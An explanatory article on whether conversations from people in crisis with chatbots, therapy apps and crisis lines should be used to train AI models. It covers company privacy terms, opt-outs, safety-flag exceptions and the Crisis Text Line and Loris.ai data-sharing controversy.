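# Should conversations with distressed users become training data for AI models?

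## What does it mean to train a model on a distressed user's conversation?

People write to chatbots, online therapists and crisis lines about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and grief. These services usually keep the messages, which can become training data. Training data is text or ratings that a developer uses to change a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Developers have a reason to want these messages because their models now answer many people in acute distress and sometimes answer them badly. The people who wrote the messages were looking for help, and probably few of them thought about their words being used for training.

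Here, a distressed user is a person whose messages show acute suffering or risk, whether or not they have a diagnosis. A crisis conversation is one in which such a person seeks help from a chatbot, an online therapist or a crisis line. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of chatbot use in mental health crises, similarly defines a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms someone's capacity to cope.

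A company can do at least nine things with a single message, and only four of them alter a model. In an invented example, a woman named Ruth opens a general chatbot at 2.40 in the morning and types, "Can't sleep again. Four months since Mum died and I keep thinking my sister would be better off without me too. Please don't tell anyone I said this."

### What can happen to the message without changing a model

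To answer Ruth, the chatbot converts her words into numbers, runs them through its parameters and produces a reply one word or piece of a word at a time. This doesn't change the parameters, so the chatbot uses the same ones to answer a stranger who writes a minute later.

This holds even when a chatbot seems to remember. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A separate model writes them, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT reads them if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. If Ruth came back on Thursday, such a note might change the answer she got by changing the text the model receives, but the model itself would be the same.

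The company also stores the exchange, and most later uses depend on this storage. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compares the published policies of five chatbots. He reports that one provider keeps chats for 30 days or five years, depending on whether the user agrees to training.

While Ruth is still typing, a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, may scan her words for suicide risk. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, runs one on its website. When it flags possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. Ruth's message is hard to classify because she mentions no plan and no wish to die, only that her sister would be better off. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for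 support while struggling with suicidal thoughts and other serious conditions, notes that earlier research links feeling like a burden to suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* warns that chatbots are not trained to recognize distress that people express indirectly.

Scanning attaches a label to Ruth's message but doesn't change any model parameters. A company can use the label to find the message among millions and either keep it out of a training set or put it in. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

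A person may then read the conversation for one of two reasons. The first is safety. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then assess them in context. Most of that post concerns violence against others, but reviewers also look at possible acute distress on teenagers' linked accounts, and the company may alert the parents.

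The other reason is quality. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. OpenAI's contractors do not see usernames, and the company tries to remove personal information first. Removing or altering details that point to a person is called de-identification, and it lowers the chance of recognition without ruling it out. OpenAI concedes that sensitive details still get through. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that reviewers reportedly also receive a summary of the user's past prompts, hobbies and background, and that users routinely ask the chatbot to keep secrets, as Ruth did. The project is separate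 from the teams that look for signs of self-harm, so a contractor could open Ruth's message to judge whether the reply was condescending or had too many emojis.

Her conversation might also go into an evaluation, which tests a model's behaviour without changing the model. Anthropic has built one from real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of these poorly. Researchers had newer models take over each conversation partway through, with the earlier replies presented as their own, and checked whether they could recover. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, responded appropriately 91% and 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. OpenAI uses AI judges to read millions of conversations and describe what went wrong in them.

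Testing a model is distinct in principle from training it, but in practice test results often influence training. A developer who sees a poor score will usually train the next model to improve it, perhaps on conversations chosen because they resemble the ones the earlier model failed.

### What changes a model

Building the classifier starts with an annotator, who reads Ruth's message and labels it, say, "suicidal thoughts, implicit". During training, the classifier predicts a label, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's label, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of examples. Ruth's words have now changed the classifier, but not the chatbot. The classifier is typically much smaller than the chatbot and outputs only a category, so it cannot reproduce her words in its output.

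Fine-tuning means training a working model further on a comparatively small, selected set of examples. A developer could pair Ruth's message with the reply that a psychiatrist thinks she should have received, then adjust the chatbot's parameters to make it more likely to reply that way to similar messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts for the company, among other tasks. The post doesn't specify whether the prompts came from real users.

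Conversations can also enter training through ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers or choose between them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could. Anthropic says it defines appropriate answers partly by feedback from people and partly by data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character. A contractor can rate Ruth's conversation, or Ruth can rate it herself by clicking a thumbs-up under a reply that comforted her. These contributions differ because the reply that pleases someone at 2.40 in the morning may not be the one a clinician would have picked.

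A company can also use a single rating both to train a model and to evaluate it. Cox describes Project Lily's reviewers as training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human, while Tech Times UK describes the same work as evaluation. Whether Ruth's conversation changed a model depends on what the company did with the rating.

The last possibility is pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a new model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages, books and code, to which a company can add its stored chats. Ruth's conversation might then help train a model released a year later. One conversation normally has a tiny effect, spread over so many parameters that nobody can locate it. Sometimes, though, a model stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation, and a developer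 cannot simply delete the passage as one would delete a file.

Users rarely get to allow some uses of their chats and refuse others. Christakis found that all five providers train on consumer chats by default, and recommends that they offer separate controls for analytics, safety and training.

### Three places to ask for help

Ruth chose a general chatbot, which people also use to debug code and plan holidays. She could have used a therapy platform, which either connects clients with a therapist by text or video or offers software built for mental health. She could also have contacted a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, where trained people respond to those in immediate danger or despair.

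It is unclear how much privacy she could expect from the chatbot, and most users seem to misjudge this. Christakis cites research in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Smith (2025), writing for the magazine Dazed, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive chats, and that people ought to have the same privacy with an AI as with a therapist.

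Some people seem to confide in chatbots because no human is listening. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A company's logs can therefore contain disclosures that no clinician ever heard, which makes them unusually intimate and unusually informative about how people in danger talk.

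A therapy platform's client has better grounds for expecting confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note, and says a human therapist would have had to report that she was a danger to herself. The exact duty varies between US states. But while in-person therapy normally leaves only the therapist's notes, therapy by text leaves a record of every word the client wrote on a company's servers.

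Someone who contacts a crisis line presumably expects a person to answer right away, who may never learn her name and who will use what she says to keep her safe. Training a model on the conversation would be a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one she gave the information for. That purpose is very different from hers, and she is in no state to study the terms.

The three settings overlap. OpenAI says ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988, Samaritans or a directory of other helplines. More people probably move the other way, from crisis services to chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* calls chatbots "de facto crisis support tools" and notes that human crisis services have barriers of their own.

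### How many people this concerns

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, which estimated the shares of ChatGPT's weekly users and messages that showed each of three kinds of sign. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society used that total to convert the first two user percentages into numbers of people. By August 2026 the total had passed 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The last column below applies the old rates to the new total and assumes, without testing, that the rates haven't changed.

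| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 800 million users | People per week at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators) | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

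OpenAI does not appear to have updated these rates. Its posts on mental health and safety in February, April and May 2026 gave no new ones, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, from November 2026, still uses the 0.15% figure.

The company warned that its numbers came from an initial analysis and might change materially, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in method change the results a great deal. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). If 1,500 of a million users show such intent, the classifier finds 1,350 of them but also flags 9,985 people who don't, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

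Other gaps make the figures too low. The user figure for suicide counts only explicit indicators, so it would probably not include Ruth. None of the rows covers severe grief. The figures are also weekly, so the number over a year is larger unless the same people return every week. They describe one company's chatbot and can't be applied to therapy platforms or crisis lines, where distress is the usual reason for writing.

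At these rates, a random sample of a million ChatGPT messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A company could drop all of them and lose almost none of its training data. But if it wants its model to do better with people like Ruth, a random sample gives it very little to learn from. It must write or simulate examples, or seek out and collect what real users said at their worst moments.

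Whether the company should do so involves four questions. The first is how it will use the data, since a person might gladly let her message train a classifier that brings up a helpline but object to its use in pretraining a commercial product. The second is whose data it is. Ruth wrote the message, but it also concerns a sister who has never opened the chatbot, and a crisis-line transcript contains a counsellor's words as well as a caller's. The third is what kind of permission the company has. A default setting that Ruth never saw is different from a request she receives weeks later, when she is sleeping again. The fourth is who benefits, which could be Ruth, the next person who writes at 2.40 in the morning, or the company that sells the model.

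## What do chatbot companies and therapy platforms now do with these conversations?

If Ruth has never opened her privacy settings, the company behind her chatbot can probably train on what she wrote. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six trained on consumer chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. In February 2026, Christakis found the same default for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and probably for DeepSeek, whose documents were vaguer. He left out Meta AI because Meta builds it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, so the Stanford study is the better source on Meta.

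Both studies examined what companies publish, so they show what a company has reserved the right to do with Ruth's message, which may be more than it actually does.

Most people don't seem to want this default. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted training as a use. King's team found that companies typically exclude enterprise customers' chats from training, so the same message could have more protection in an employer's account than in a personal one.

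### How to refuse, and what refusing costs

The table combines Christakis's findings from 23 February 2026 with Anthropic's help pages on Claude. The other four companies may have changed their terms since then.

| Service | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse | Does feedback override a refusal? | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", use the privacy portal, or use Temporary Chat | Yes, for the whole conversation | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
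| Gemini | Generally, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | Apparently | Up to 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off |
| Claude | Yes | Turn off the model improvement setting or use an incognito chat | Yes, for the whole conversation | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Grok | Yes | Separate settings on X and grok.com, or Private Chat | Yes, for the whole conversation | Deleted and private chats: 30 days |
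| DeepSeek | Probably | The policy mentions a right to refuse but not clear steps | Unclear | Unclear |

What users lose by refusing to let their chats be used for training depends on the company. OpenAI lets them turn off training and keep their chat history. Google generally stops saving chats when a user turns off "Keep Activity". This matters to someone who returns to the same thread every few nights to talk about her mother. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, she also loses features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. King's team objected to OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing feel selfish and doesn't explain what the company does with the data.

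X's help page offers Grok users a setting that turns off training, but under terms in force since January 2026, X also claims a licence to use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, the licence appears to undercut the setting.

A refusal also can't undo training that has already happened. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that when a user turns the setting off, the company stops using her old and new chats in future training. Chats already used remain in training runs under way and in finished models, even if she later deletes them.

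Reviewers may still read a conversation even if the user refuses to let the company train on it. Christakis found that all five companies reserve the right to human review, and that only Google warns users about it in the chat interface, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them.

### What a thumbs-up can undo

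Suppose Ruth has turned training off in ChatGPT. After an hour of talking, she presses the thumbs-up under a reply that comforted her. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including what she wrote about her sister.

Christakis counts at least two companies with this rule, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic has it too. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It first removes the link to the user's account, and it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other chats. Google says it won't use future chats to improve its models if "Keep Activity" is off and the user submits no feedback, which implies that submitting feedback changes this. If so, four of the five companies have the rule.

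The rule is defensible because a reply that a user marks as bad is hard to understand without the messages before it, and someone who reports a dangerous answer presumably wants the company to look at it. Anthropic's evaluation on suicide and self-harm relied on exchanges that users had shared in this way. But a user may click thumbs-up just to say thanks, and one who has already refused training has no obvious reason to think that the click cancels her refusal. X explains the override on a help page but not beside the setting where users refuse. A company could avoid the problem by asking users, when they click, whether it may use the rest of the conversation.

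### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic has changed its terms more than most. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, allowed the company to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in or reported the material, or if Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation for review.

That August, Anthropic reversed the default. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as "giving users the choice" and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a group that tracks changes in online terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent.

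Both descriptions are fair. Existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude, and new users see the setting when they sign up, so it is more visible than most. But the switch was on by default, so anyone who accepted the new terms without changing it agreed to training. Someone who signs up during a crisis has to make the choice then.

The choice also decides whether Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days or, in de-identified form, for up to five years. The new terms cover old conversations if the user resumes them, so a person who reopened a thread from the week of a funeral could bring it under the new setting. Anthropic argued that the additional data would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This could benefit distressed users, because an inaccurate classifier may label grief as an emergency.

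### The safety-flag exception

Under a safety-flag exception in its policy, Anthropic can use a conversation flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training and never touched the feedback buttons.

ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, shows the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy side by side. In the July version, Anthropic says that even if a user opts out, it "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" when conversations "are flagged for safety review" or the user has reported them. Inputs are what the user submits, and Outputs are what Claude produces. Anthropic says it uses flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance AI safety research.

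A later version, dated 10 September 2026, was current when the site last captured it on 21 October. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page of machine-written summaries, that version kept the exception and its main changes concerned Korean residents. The page also describes the July revision as widening the exception, which seems to be wrong because the January and July clauses differ only in their numbering.

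The exception is older than the change of default. Anthropic already had it in May 2024, and it appears again in Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), effective that June. At that time it was an exception to a general promise not to train on users' chats. Between February 2025 and January 2026 the wording changed in three ways:

| | February 2025 | January and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A flag for "Trust & Safety review" | A flag for "safety review" |
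| What Anthropic does | "may use or analyze" the chats | "will use" them |
| Purpose | Detecting and enforcing breaches of the Usage Policy, including by training models for the Trust and Safety team | Detecting harmful content, enforcing policies or advancing AI safety research |

Safety research is a much broader purpose than enforcing rules. It could include studying how a model responds to someone with delusions, which has little to do with catching people who misuse Claude.

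It is less clear which models are trained on flagged chats. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* mentions models for its Safeguards team, which suggests internal tools. These needn't all be classifiers, since the February 2025 policy referred to internal "classification and generative models". A generative model writes text, so it could in principle reproduce a passage it had memorised. In a separate policy on model training, Anthropic also lists chats flagged for breaking its Usage Policy among its sources of training data, and says it may use the same material at more than one stage of training. Read literally, this could allow flagged chats to be used to train Claude itself. Anthropic may not do that in practice, but the documents don't clearly rule it out.

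Some exception of this kind is easy to defend. If people who plan fraud with a chatbot could keep their chats out of the training data for safety classifiers by changing a setting, many would, and the classifiers would learn mostly from the careless ones. This argument is weaker for distress. Ruth isn't trying to evade detection, and others in her position might agree to help if asked later.

Christakis found that most of the companies, like Anthropic, reserve the right to use conversations for safety purposes, including training safety classifiers, after a user has refused training. Anthropic stands out partly because it states this exception plainly.

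### Does a suicide flag count?

Anthropic's systems can flag a conversation for reasons including possible suicide risk and a suspected breach of the Usage Policy, the company's rules on what people may do with Claude. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes the suicide classifier, which triggers the helpline banner, as a way to find moments when someone could use more support. It is unclear whether a flag from this classifier also sends the conversation to "safety review", which would remove the protection the user gained by opting out of training.

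Neither Anthropic nor any other company in the comparison appears to have said publicly whether a suicide or self-harm flag has such an effect. The published wording can be read in two ways.

Several passages suggest that chats are flagged only for suspected rule-breaking. Anthropic's policy on model training refers to chats flagged "for violating our Usage Policy", and its page on storage uses similar words. Ruth broke no rule by saying that her sister would be better off without her. A chat in which a user asked for help with a suicide attempt might be flagged, because a classifier could label a request for harmful instructions as misuse as well as distress.

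Other passages are broad enough to include distress. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* warns that the company may still use conversations "if our safety classifiers flag" them, and a classifier for suicide risk is a safety classifier in the ordinary sense. The July 2026 policy also added protecting "your safety or that of any other person" to Anthropic's purposes for using personal data. That addition isn't about training, but it makes it harder to argue that "safety" in the policy refers only to misuse.

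The narrower interpretation seems more likely for a message like Ruth's, because Anthropic describes the suicide classifier as a way to offer help and describes flagged training data mostly in terms of violations. But that interpretation isn't certain enough for her to rely on.

If the broader interpretation is right, the exception covers many people who aren't suicidal. In a protocol on suicide risk, Anthropic says its systems also look for users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and for fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist or a worried friend could therefore lose the protection of an opt-out. Classifier mistakes would add more people. In the previous section's hypothetical example, about seven in eight flags fell on someone without suicidal intent.

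Anthropic also stores a conversation longer if it is flagged for breaking the rules. It keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. On its page about sensitive data, the company promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, then gives the warning about flagged conversations without explaining whether a flag overrides incognito mode.

### Separate rules for health

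OpenAI has gone furthest in separating health conversations from others. In January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, a section of the chatbot for health and wellness questions, where users can connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models", and extended this to files and memories in a help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*. A foundation model is a large general model such as the one that writes ChatGPT's answers. The promise doesn't mention smaller models, such as classifiers.

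OpenAI may since have weakened its ban on training with Health conversations. In a copy of its *Health Privacy Policy* from June 2026, the company tells users that they can choose whether their conversations and memories help train its foundation models. This protects users less than a ban, especially if training is on by default. The same policy lets conversations that use Health create memories that personalise future chats, whereas the help page had described Health memories as separate from the rest of ChatGPT. It isn't clear when OpenAI made these changes or how it announced them.

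American law doesn't generally prevent a company from revising such a promise. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, noted in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the United States has no general privacy law and that each company sets its own rules for this kind of data.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI describes as a place to prepare for appointments, understand test results and compare insurance, is not a service for people in crisis. ChatGPT may suggest moving to Health if a user raises a health question in an ordinary chat, but Ruth didn't ask one. If she stayed in the ordinary chat, the ordinary terms would apply, even though she might most want Health's special terms at that moment.

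Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* applies to residents of Washington and of states with similar laws, and it overrides the company's main privacy policy where the two conflict. It allows Anthropic to use these residents' health data "in an aggregated form" to improve its services. The policy defines health data to include conditions, symptoms and anything from which someone could infer them.

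A Washington resident who told Claude about her depression might therefore argue that Anthropic can't train on her actual words, but that argument is uncertain. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the document as being for people who connect outside health apps to Claude, which suggests a narrower scope than the definition does. The document also lets Anthropic use health data to investigate breaches of the Usage Policy, so it might not protect a flagged conversation.

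In these documents, neither company sets out separate training rules for crisis conversations. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive topics and says no existing consumer feature does the same job.

### Therapy platforms

A mental health app that runs on Claude or another company's model may not be subject to the model developer's consumer terms. Anthropic's January 2026 policy left decisions about user data to the operators of apps built on Claude and referred users to the operator's policy. Christakis also left specialised healthcare services out of his comparison. Therapy app users therefore can't assume that anything in the table above applies to them.

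Talkspace, an American therapy platform, has a data bank of 140 million messages, according to its chief executive. In June 2026 the company also had its own new chatbot, Tee.

An archive of text therapy would be useful to a developer because it already pairs clients' messages with professionals' replies, and developers use pairs of this kind for fine-tuning. A general chatbot company has to pay clinicians to write those replies. The archive might also show whether a client came back the following week and whether she seemed better, which is hard to learn from a single night's chat with ChatGPT.

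But 140 million is the number of messages Talkspace holds, which doesn't establish that Tee learned from all, or any, of them. A platform could use its archive to train a classifier that alerts therapists to suicide risk, to test a chatbot trained on other data, or to train the chatbot directly. Terms that allow a company to "improve services" with de-identified records could cover all of these uses, so a client who read the terms would know only that her messages might be used.

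The same caution applies to Lyra, which provides mental health care through employers, and to Slingshot, the company behind the therapy chatbot Ash. Whether a therapy model was trained on distressed users' conversations depends on where its training text came from. Dialogues that clinicians invent for training involve no clients. A platform's own sessions involve people who at least chose that platform, while transcripts licensed from a clinic could contain the words of patients who have never heard of the company that trained on them.

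## What happened when crisis lines shared their conversations?

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers answer people in crisis by text message, free and at any hour. It used the messages to train counsellors and to decide whom to answer first. It also shared them with university researchers and used them to help a company build customer service software. The arrangement with the company ended three days after a news story about it.

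Crisis Text Line opened in August 2013. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) reports that by January 2018 its volunteer counsellors had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people. For each conversation, the service had a transcript, the times of the messages, the texter's area code and a survey the counsellor filled in afterwards.

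The fullest inside account comes from danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member. When the arrangement with the company became a scandal, boyd (2022) explained in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* how she had justified each use of the data, including the one she came to regret.

### From running the service to improving it

The service had to store messages because one counsellor might need to hand a conversation to another, and a texter might return hours or days later. The board decided that anyone could have their data deleted by sending a codeword. Counsellors learned to explain this to texters who asked. The terms of service also mentioned it, but boyd knew that nobody in a crisis reads those, so a texter who didn't ask probably never heard of the codeword.

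The board next considered whether new volunteer counsellors could learn from earlier conversations. Their training course had at first drawn on other services, academic literature and professional advice. Using the conversations for training was a secondary use, since it went beyond caring for the person who had written the messages. The terms allowed it, but boyd thought this answered only the legal question. She decided that using the texts without explicit consent was ethical and that not using them would be unethical, because the organisation existed to help people in crisis and better counsellors would help them more.

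Triage involved a model, unlike that use, which taught people. On busy nights more people write than the counsellors can answer, so software analyses the opening messages and moves the people who seem to be in most danger up the queue. Nancy Lublin, the co-founder and chief executive at the time, described a related tool in a 2015 talk that Eysenbach (2025) quotes in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. She said that if a texter used the words "numbs" and "sleeve", the system found a 99% match for cutting and suggested questions for the counsellor to ask.

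Crisis Text Line reported in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that its triage algorithm, informed by more than 200 million messages, was "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk. It didn't define "effective". If the figure means that the algorithm finds 86 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the other 14 wait in the ordinary queue, and it doesn't show how many lower-risk people are placed ahead of them.

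For years, boyd worried about triage because opening messages can mislead and the signals in them can be biased. But if counsellors answered in order of arrival, someone in the middle of a suicide attempt might wait behind someone who could safely wait. She concluded that the organisation had a duty to keep improving the triage algorithm, even though this meant using one person's data to help another without direct consent. She opposed automating the conversations themselves.

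Triage is the strongest part of boyd's case. Texters who move up the queue do so partly because of data from earlier texters, who were in the same kind of danger. The claim that it would be unethical not to use the texts is harder to defend, because the organisation might have asked some texters for permission later, when they were safe. But asking later could also have done harm, and boyd didn't know the healthiest way to contact someone again after a suicide attempt.

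### Opening the data to universities

Academic researchers asked for access early on. In her own field, boyd had generally opposed research on people's private data without their consent, and she knew that texters weren't agreeing to be studied. She supported this research because the organisation couldn't analyse all its data alone, and because the findings might improve counselling and help other services. She oversaw the research for the board, and proposals had to serve the organisation's mission as well as a researcher's curiosity.

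Pisani and colleagues describe the resulting pilot, which ran for 18 months in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $900,000. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped to write the rules. These addressed four concerns:

| Concern | What Crisis Text Line did |
|---|---|
| Research ethics | Sent texters a link to its terms before each conversation; had staff and the committee review proposals; required approval from an ethics review board, an independent committee that must approve research on people |
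| Confidentiality | Removed names, addresses and similar details; blurred or changed others, such as the name of a university; gave each team only the variables it needed, for up to a year |
| Security | Kept the data on virtual machines with copying and export disabled; signed agreements with each lead researcher and university |
| Reputation and usefulness | Favoured projects of value to texters; barred projects that aimed to make money; checked manuscripts for privacy breaches, stigmatising language and misleading context |

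More than 100 teams applied and 20 got in, at an average of about $45,000 per project. One team looked for the language young victims of abuse use when they seek help. Another mapped use of the service across Montana to find unmet needs.

Crisis Text Line judged that the pilot had protected texters and produced value. The evidence for value was thin, because none of the teams had published its analysis when the paper was written. The evaluation was also internal, and several of the paper's authors had helped design or run the programme.

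The safeguards were real but expensive to maintain. The organisation had underestimated the work of building a separate dataset for each team, fixing software and checking results. It replaced the open programme with a few long-term research partners and short fellowships at its own offices, where it could supervise researchers closely.

### The licence to Loris

While the pilot was recruiting, Crisis Text Line promised researchers and the public that it would never share data for commercial use. The answer on its website to a question about selling data was "Nope. Heck no. Not gonna happen.", followed by "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that this wording was gone from the site by 29 July 2017. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed on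 16 November, and on 10 January 2018 it received a licence to use de-identified transcripts.

Lublin ran both organisations. Loris said publicly that it would use the charity's training methods and "large sentiment-rich data corpus" to build customer service software.

Money was part of the reason. The organisation's income in 2017 was only $2.6 million, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*, and the board worried about how to keep the service going. The board had turned down offers to buy the data outright and didn't want to bill insurers, who also wanted the data. Volunteers kept saying their crisis training helped them at work and at home, so Lublin proposed selling training to companies. The board let her do this through a separate business, in which the charity kept a significant share and the right to a board seat.

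Some directors saw Loris as a possible source of income, but boyd voted for it because fewer people might need a crisis line if the company taught more of them to handle painful conversations. The data seemed protected, since Loris would get scrubbed text under an agreement modelled on the one for researchers.

However, the agreement can't have carried over every condition that researchers faced. The academic programme barred projects that targeted for-profit ventures or planned to make money from their results, and Loris existed to do both. The benefit to people in crisis had also become remote, because texters' words would help companies calm angry customers, which might then make the world slightly kinder. The same reasoning could justify giving the data to almost any business that promised to reduce stress.

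She wrote that she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022, though she didn't say which fact would have changed her mind. She also asked her peers whether any structure could properly pass a non-profit's lessons to a for-profit company. She still defended the other uses.

### Three days in January 2022

Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reports that Reierson had raised concerns inside the organisation, which dismissed him in August 2021. He set up a website calling for reform. A petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, objected to the commercial use while supporting the service "100%". *Crisis Data*, an ethics case study from Santa Clara University, reports that other volunteers were shocked to learn from the campaign that the company existed.

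Politico published its report on Friday 28 January 2022. Jennifer King, whose Stanford team later studied chatbot companies' privacy policies, told Politico that the crisis line might have legal consent but questioned whether it had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent".

Crisis Text Line at first defended the arrangement. It stressed that Loris was the only for-profit company to have received scrubbed conversations and that nobody had received personally identifiable information. It also cited two endorsements, but neither covered Loris. One was the 2019 paper on the academic pilot, which Crisis Text Line staff co-wrote and which concerned non-commercial research. The other came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that had once called Crisis Text Line "a model steward of personal data".

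EPIC (2022) objected to this use of its words. It had based its praise on a conversation about data for academic research in which nobody mentioned Loris, and it had not done a technical review. It argued that commercial use was wrong however thoroughly the organisation scrubbed the messages, because the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, also wrote to both organisations to demand that they stop.

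Crisis Text Line announced on Monday 31 January, in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, that it had ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. It added a plain-language summary to its terms and promised to look for better ways to obtain consent. Loris hadn't accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and the board had frozen the agreement after a change of leadership that year, so the announcement mostly affected data that Loris already held.

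### Did Loris keep what it had built?

In August 2021, Loris was still advertising its origins in Crisis Text Line. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes the company as saying that intelligence "drawn from analysing nearly 200 million messages" was "at the core of the AI". Crisis Text Line claimed a similar total the following January, so the number may describe the charity's whole archive rather than the data Loris received. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from online shopping and other businesses.

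Neither organisation appears to have said publicly what happened to models already trained on the crisis messages. Crisis Text Line's announcement mentions only data. Three years later its chief executive, Dena Trujillo, went slightly further, writing in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (2025) that the organisation had "required the return or deletion" of any data Loris had accessed, but she didn't mention models either.

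Deleting transcripts doesn't change a model already trained on them, so Loris could have complied fully and still kept a product shaped by the messages. It could also have retrained its models on business data until little of the original influence remained. In October 2025 Contentsquare (2025), which analyses how customers behave online, announced that it had completed its purchase of Loris. If any of those early models survived, Contentsquare now owns them, and most of the texters have probably never heard of it.

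### The dispute over research

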